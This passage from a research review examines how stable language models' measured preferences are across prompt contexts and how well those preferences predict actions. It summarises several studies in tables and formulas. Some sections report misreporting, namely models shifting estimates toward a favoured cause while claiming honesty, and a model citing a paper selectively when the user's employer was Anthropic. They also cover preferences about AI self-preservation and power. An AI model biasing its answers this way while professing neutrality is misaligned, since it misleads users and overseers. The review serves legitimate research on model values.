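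The formula for rank correlation explains how both can happen:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 between two rankings means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 833, so the typical outcome can still move by about four places. Saving a life stays above receiving money, and receiving money stays above owing it, but outcomes ranked close together change places. The 60.8% figure is also high partly because each outcome has ten chances to change, one for each pair of contexts, and 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant.

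The size of the changes depended on the subject:

| Domain | Average change in rank | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human life | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 2.7 | 22% |
| Power and resources for AI | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Outcomes involving animals changed most, and self-preservation was no less stable than the average outcome, although Trhlik and colleagues emphasise that human life and self-preservation, the subjects of the most alarming claims in earlier work, are among the least stable. Domains may differ in stability partly because some contain outcomes with closer scores. The human-life outcomes are a death averted or a year of life added in one of seven regions, so their scores are probably close, and a small shift can reorder them. The scores for nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's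 disease are too far apart for a small shift to reorder them.

Even so, the reordering can affect important choices. In a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

Claude had the largest share of significant comparisons, 33%, and Llama 3.1 8B the smallest, 12%, even though their outcomes shifted by similar amounts on average, 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. A plausible reason for the difference is that Claude answers more consistently within each context, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect.

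The sizes of the utilities varied more across contexts than their order did. The researchers divided one outcome's utility by another's in each context, then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The median factor averaged 2.47 across models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude. An outcome worth two units of another in one context could be worth almost five in another. The exchange rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

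These are ratios of utilities, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are ratios of quantities. A ratio of utilities can change sharply when the lower number is near zero, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 halves it. Noise alone would also make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest. The factor between two contexts, 1.55 for the median pair of outcomes, is therefore a better guide to how much a single change of task matters. Still, reframing the questions about lives had also changed GPT-4o's exchange rates without changing the order of the groups, so magnitudes were less stable than order under both methods.

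### Why a bare question is itself a context

A language model's output always depends on the whole prompt, so we cannot assume that the neutral prompt reveals the model's own opinion and that the other contexts distort it. A bare question with two lettered options resembles an exam or a survey, and post-training gives the model a default way of answering such prompts. Deleting the line about a news article therefore replaces one set of cues with another.

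The results fit this explanation. The neutral prompt's rankings were the second most different from the rest, after Reddit's. They might be expected to lie near the middle of the others if the prompt removed the influence of context. Under the neutral prompt, the models reasoned formally, as in an essay, and hedged more than in any other context. They also tended to reach a verdict in the final third of the text, compared with around the middle for a news article.

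However, a model may change its answer without changing its preference. A ghostwriter might favour Brazil in a vlog and Switzerland in a newspaper while having a settled private opinion about both. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in what it infers the user expects. The vlog script even requires the model to speak as the user. Readers get the same bias either way, but the distinction matters for predicting what a model would do when it acts on its own.

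The effect on longer writing may also be small. In an exploratory test, nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics across the five contexts, and software scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking changed with the context, but the underlying score differences had a median of only 0.3 percentage points.

### From stated preferences to actions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts with its decisions in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a decision about a trolley problem is still hypothetical, so it does not reveal a preference in the economists' sense.

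The gap between the values a model states in the abstract and those it favors in dilemmas also depends on how it is measured. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value in every abstract comparison, the resulting ranking correlated with its ranking from the dilemmas at about 0.2. When it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and the researchers used only its definite answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The dilemma method stayed the same, so the increase came from how the researchers measured the abstract preferences.

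When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. These models gave so few definite answers that the second ranking was based on little data. A low correlation can therefore mean that a model contradicts itself, or only that it has no firm ranking to compare.

Shen and colleagues tested the link between values and conduct more directly. For each survey question, GPT-4 Turbo wrote ten everyday scenarios, each with two actions that express opposing values, and GPT-4 filtered out unsuitable scenarios. In one scenario about the importance of family, a character's spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby assisted living facility. The tested models rated how much they favoured each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' survey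 answers. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. The highest were about 0.4, for two Qwen models, while some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one.

Noise can weaken such a correlation. If each measure has a reliability between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (no noise), then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.3. Shen and colleagues averaged over prompt styles and option orders, which removes some of the noise, but the scenarios can also be poor tests of the value. For example, someone who cares deeply about family might well choose the assisted living facility. The result is good evidence that survey answers poorly predict a model's judgments about particular actions, but weaker evidence that the model's values don't influence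 those judgments.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models do better work when it could lead to an outcome they prefer. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

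| What the prompt added | Win rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome | 51.2% | A low-ranked outcome |
| A direct appeal to do well | 76.8% | No appeal |
| A harmful outcome | 40.5% | No outcome |

The first figure is indistinguishable from 50%. Since the direct appeal worked, the models could write better and the judges could recognize the improvement. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* concludes that rankings from forced choices do not act as incentives. It also cites work by Slama and colleagues. In that work, models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

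*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions to predict their choices in the final round of games, where they have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the size of the error varied by game and model.

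In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, choices had a real but modest consequence, because the model had to start on the task it picked. The 20 models showed clear preferences that were similar across models, with a median correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of question types. They preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments or recommending products, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the user. Some preferences therefore carry over to a model's behavior when the choice is itself an action.

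### Preferences in answers that should not depend on them

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for the influence of values where users would not want any. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the user and a friend will donate to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second prompt swaps the causes. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when there is no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. The measure of bias is

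bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, which means that 90% of their estimates favoured the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%. Claude models often adjusted their assumptions until the total crossed the threshold, while insisting in their reasoning that the estimate was honest.

In a more realistic task, a user choosing between two jobs asked only for research papers on whether interesting work matters. One paper, on how employees can reshape their jobs, supports taking the duller job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of replies when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic.

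In both tasks, the researchers inferred the model's values from the same behaviour they wanted to explain. Their test with leisure activities measured the model's preferences separately. GPT-5.5 rated 100 activities from 0 to 100, 20 times each. In new conversations, a group of friends gave it two activities and asked it to pick one completely at random. Over 10,000 pairs, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

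Giving GPT-5.5 a clock as a source of randomness reduced the correlation only to 0.53. The model used the clock every time but often picked a rule for interpreting the reading only after it had the reading. A coin-flip tool, whose results have an obvious interpretation, reduced the correlation to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

The ratings might also reflect what the model considers good for the friends. Betley and colleagues scored this separately and found that the model's own preferences usually predicted its choices better, but the two sets of scores were too similar to rule out this explanation.

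### How weak and strong links can both be real

Shen and colleagues found that measured values barely predict judgments about actions, while Betley and colleagues found that they can predict choices very well. One reason for the difference is that the values and choices in the Betley study were more closely related. GPT-5.5 rated a hike and then chose between that hike and something else. A survey answer about the importance of family is a less direct guide to a decision about elderly parents, which also depends on money, space and the parents' own wishes.

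Averaging also widens the gap, because each leisure activity appeared in about 200 pairs and its selection rate therefore contains little noise. A correlation of 0.82 between averages does not mean that a rating predicts any single choice that well. The two studies also used different models, with Shen and colleagues testing open models from 2024 or earlier and Betley and colleagues testing leading ones from 2026.

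The situation probably matters most. The friends' question had no correct answer, and the model had no other reason to favour either activity, so even a mild preference could decide it. When a coin gave the model another way to decide, most of the bias disappeared. Similarly, a model estimating something obscure has room to adjust an assumption. An essay offers no such easy adjustment, and the model may write it to its usual standard whatever the prize.

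A weak preference could also explain why the promised prizes had no effect. Harmful prizes did lower the quality of the writing, but the contrast between a good cause and a bad one is starker than one between two groups whose lives a sponsor might save. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so preferences can sometimes affect effort too.

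Taken together, the tests suggest that the more precisely a researcher states a model's values, the less of the statement carries over to another setting:

| Feature | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse order | Saving lives ranks above receiving money, and money above debt; rankings correlate at 0.96 between contexts | Little, in the contexts tested so far |
| Fine order | About 78% of comparisons between contexts show no significant change in an outcome's rank | 60.8% of outcomes change rank between at least one pair of contexts |
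| Magnitudes | Sometimes the direction of a difference, as with GPT-4o's rates for lives after rewording | Ratios of utilities, by a median factor of 2.47 across five contexts |
| Actions | Direct choices between things the model has rated, when nothing else decides them | Judgments about particular actions, which correlate with survey values at mostly 0.1 to 0.3, and quality of work, which preferred outcomes do not improve |
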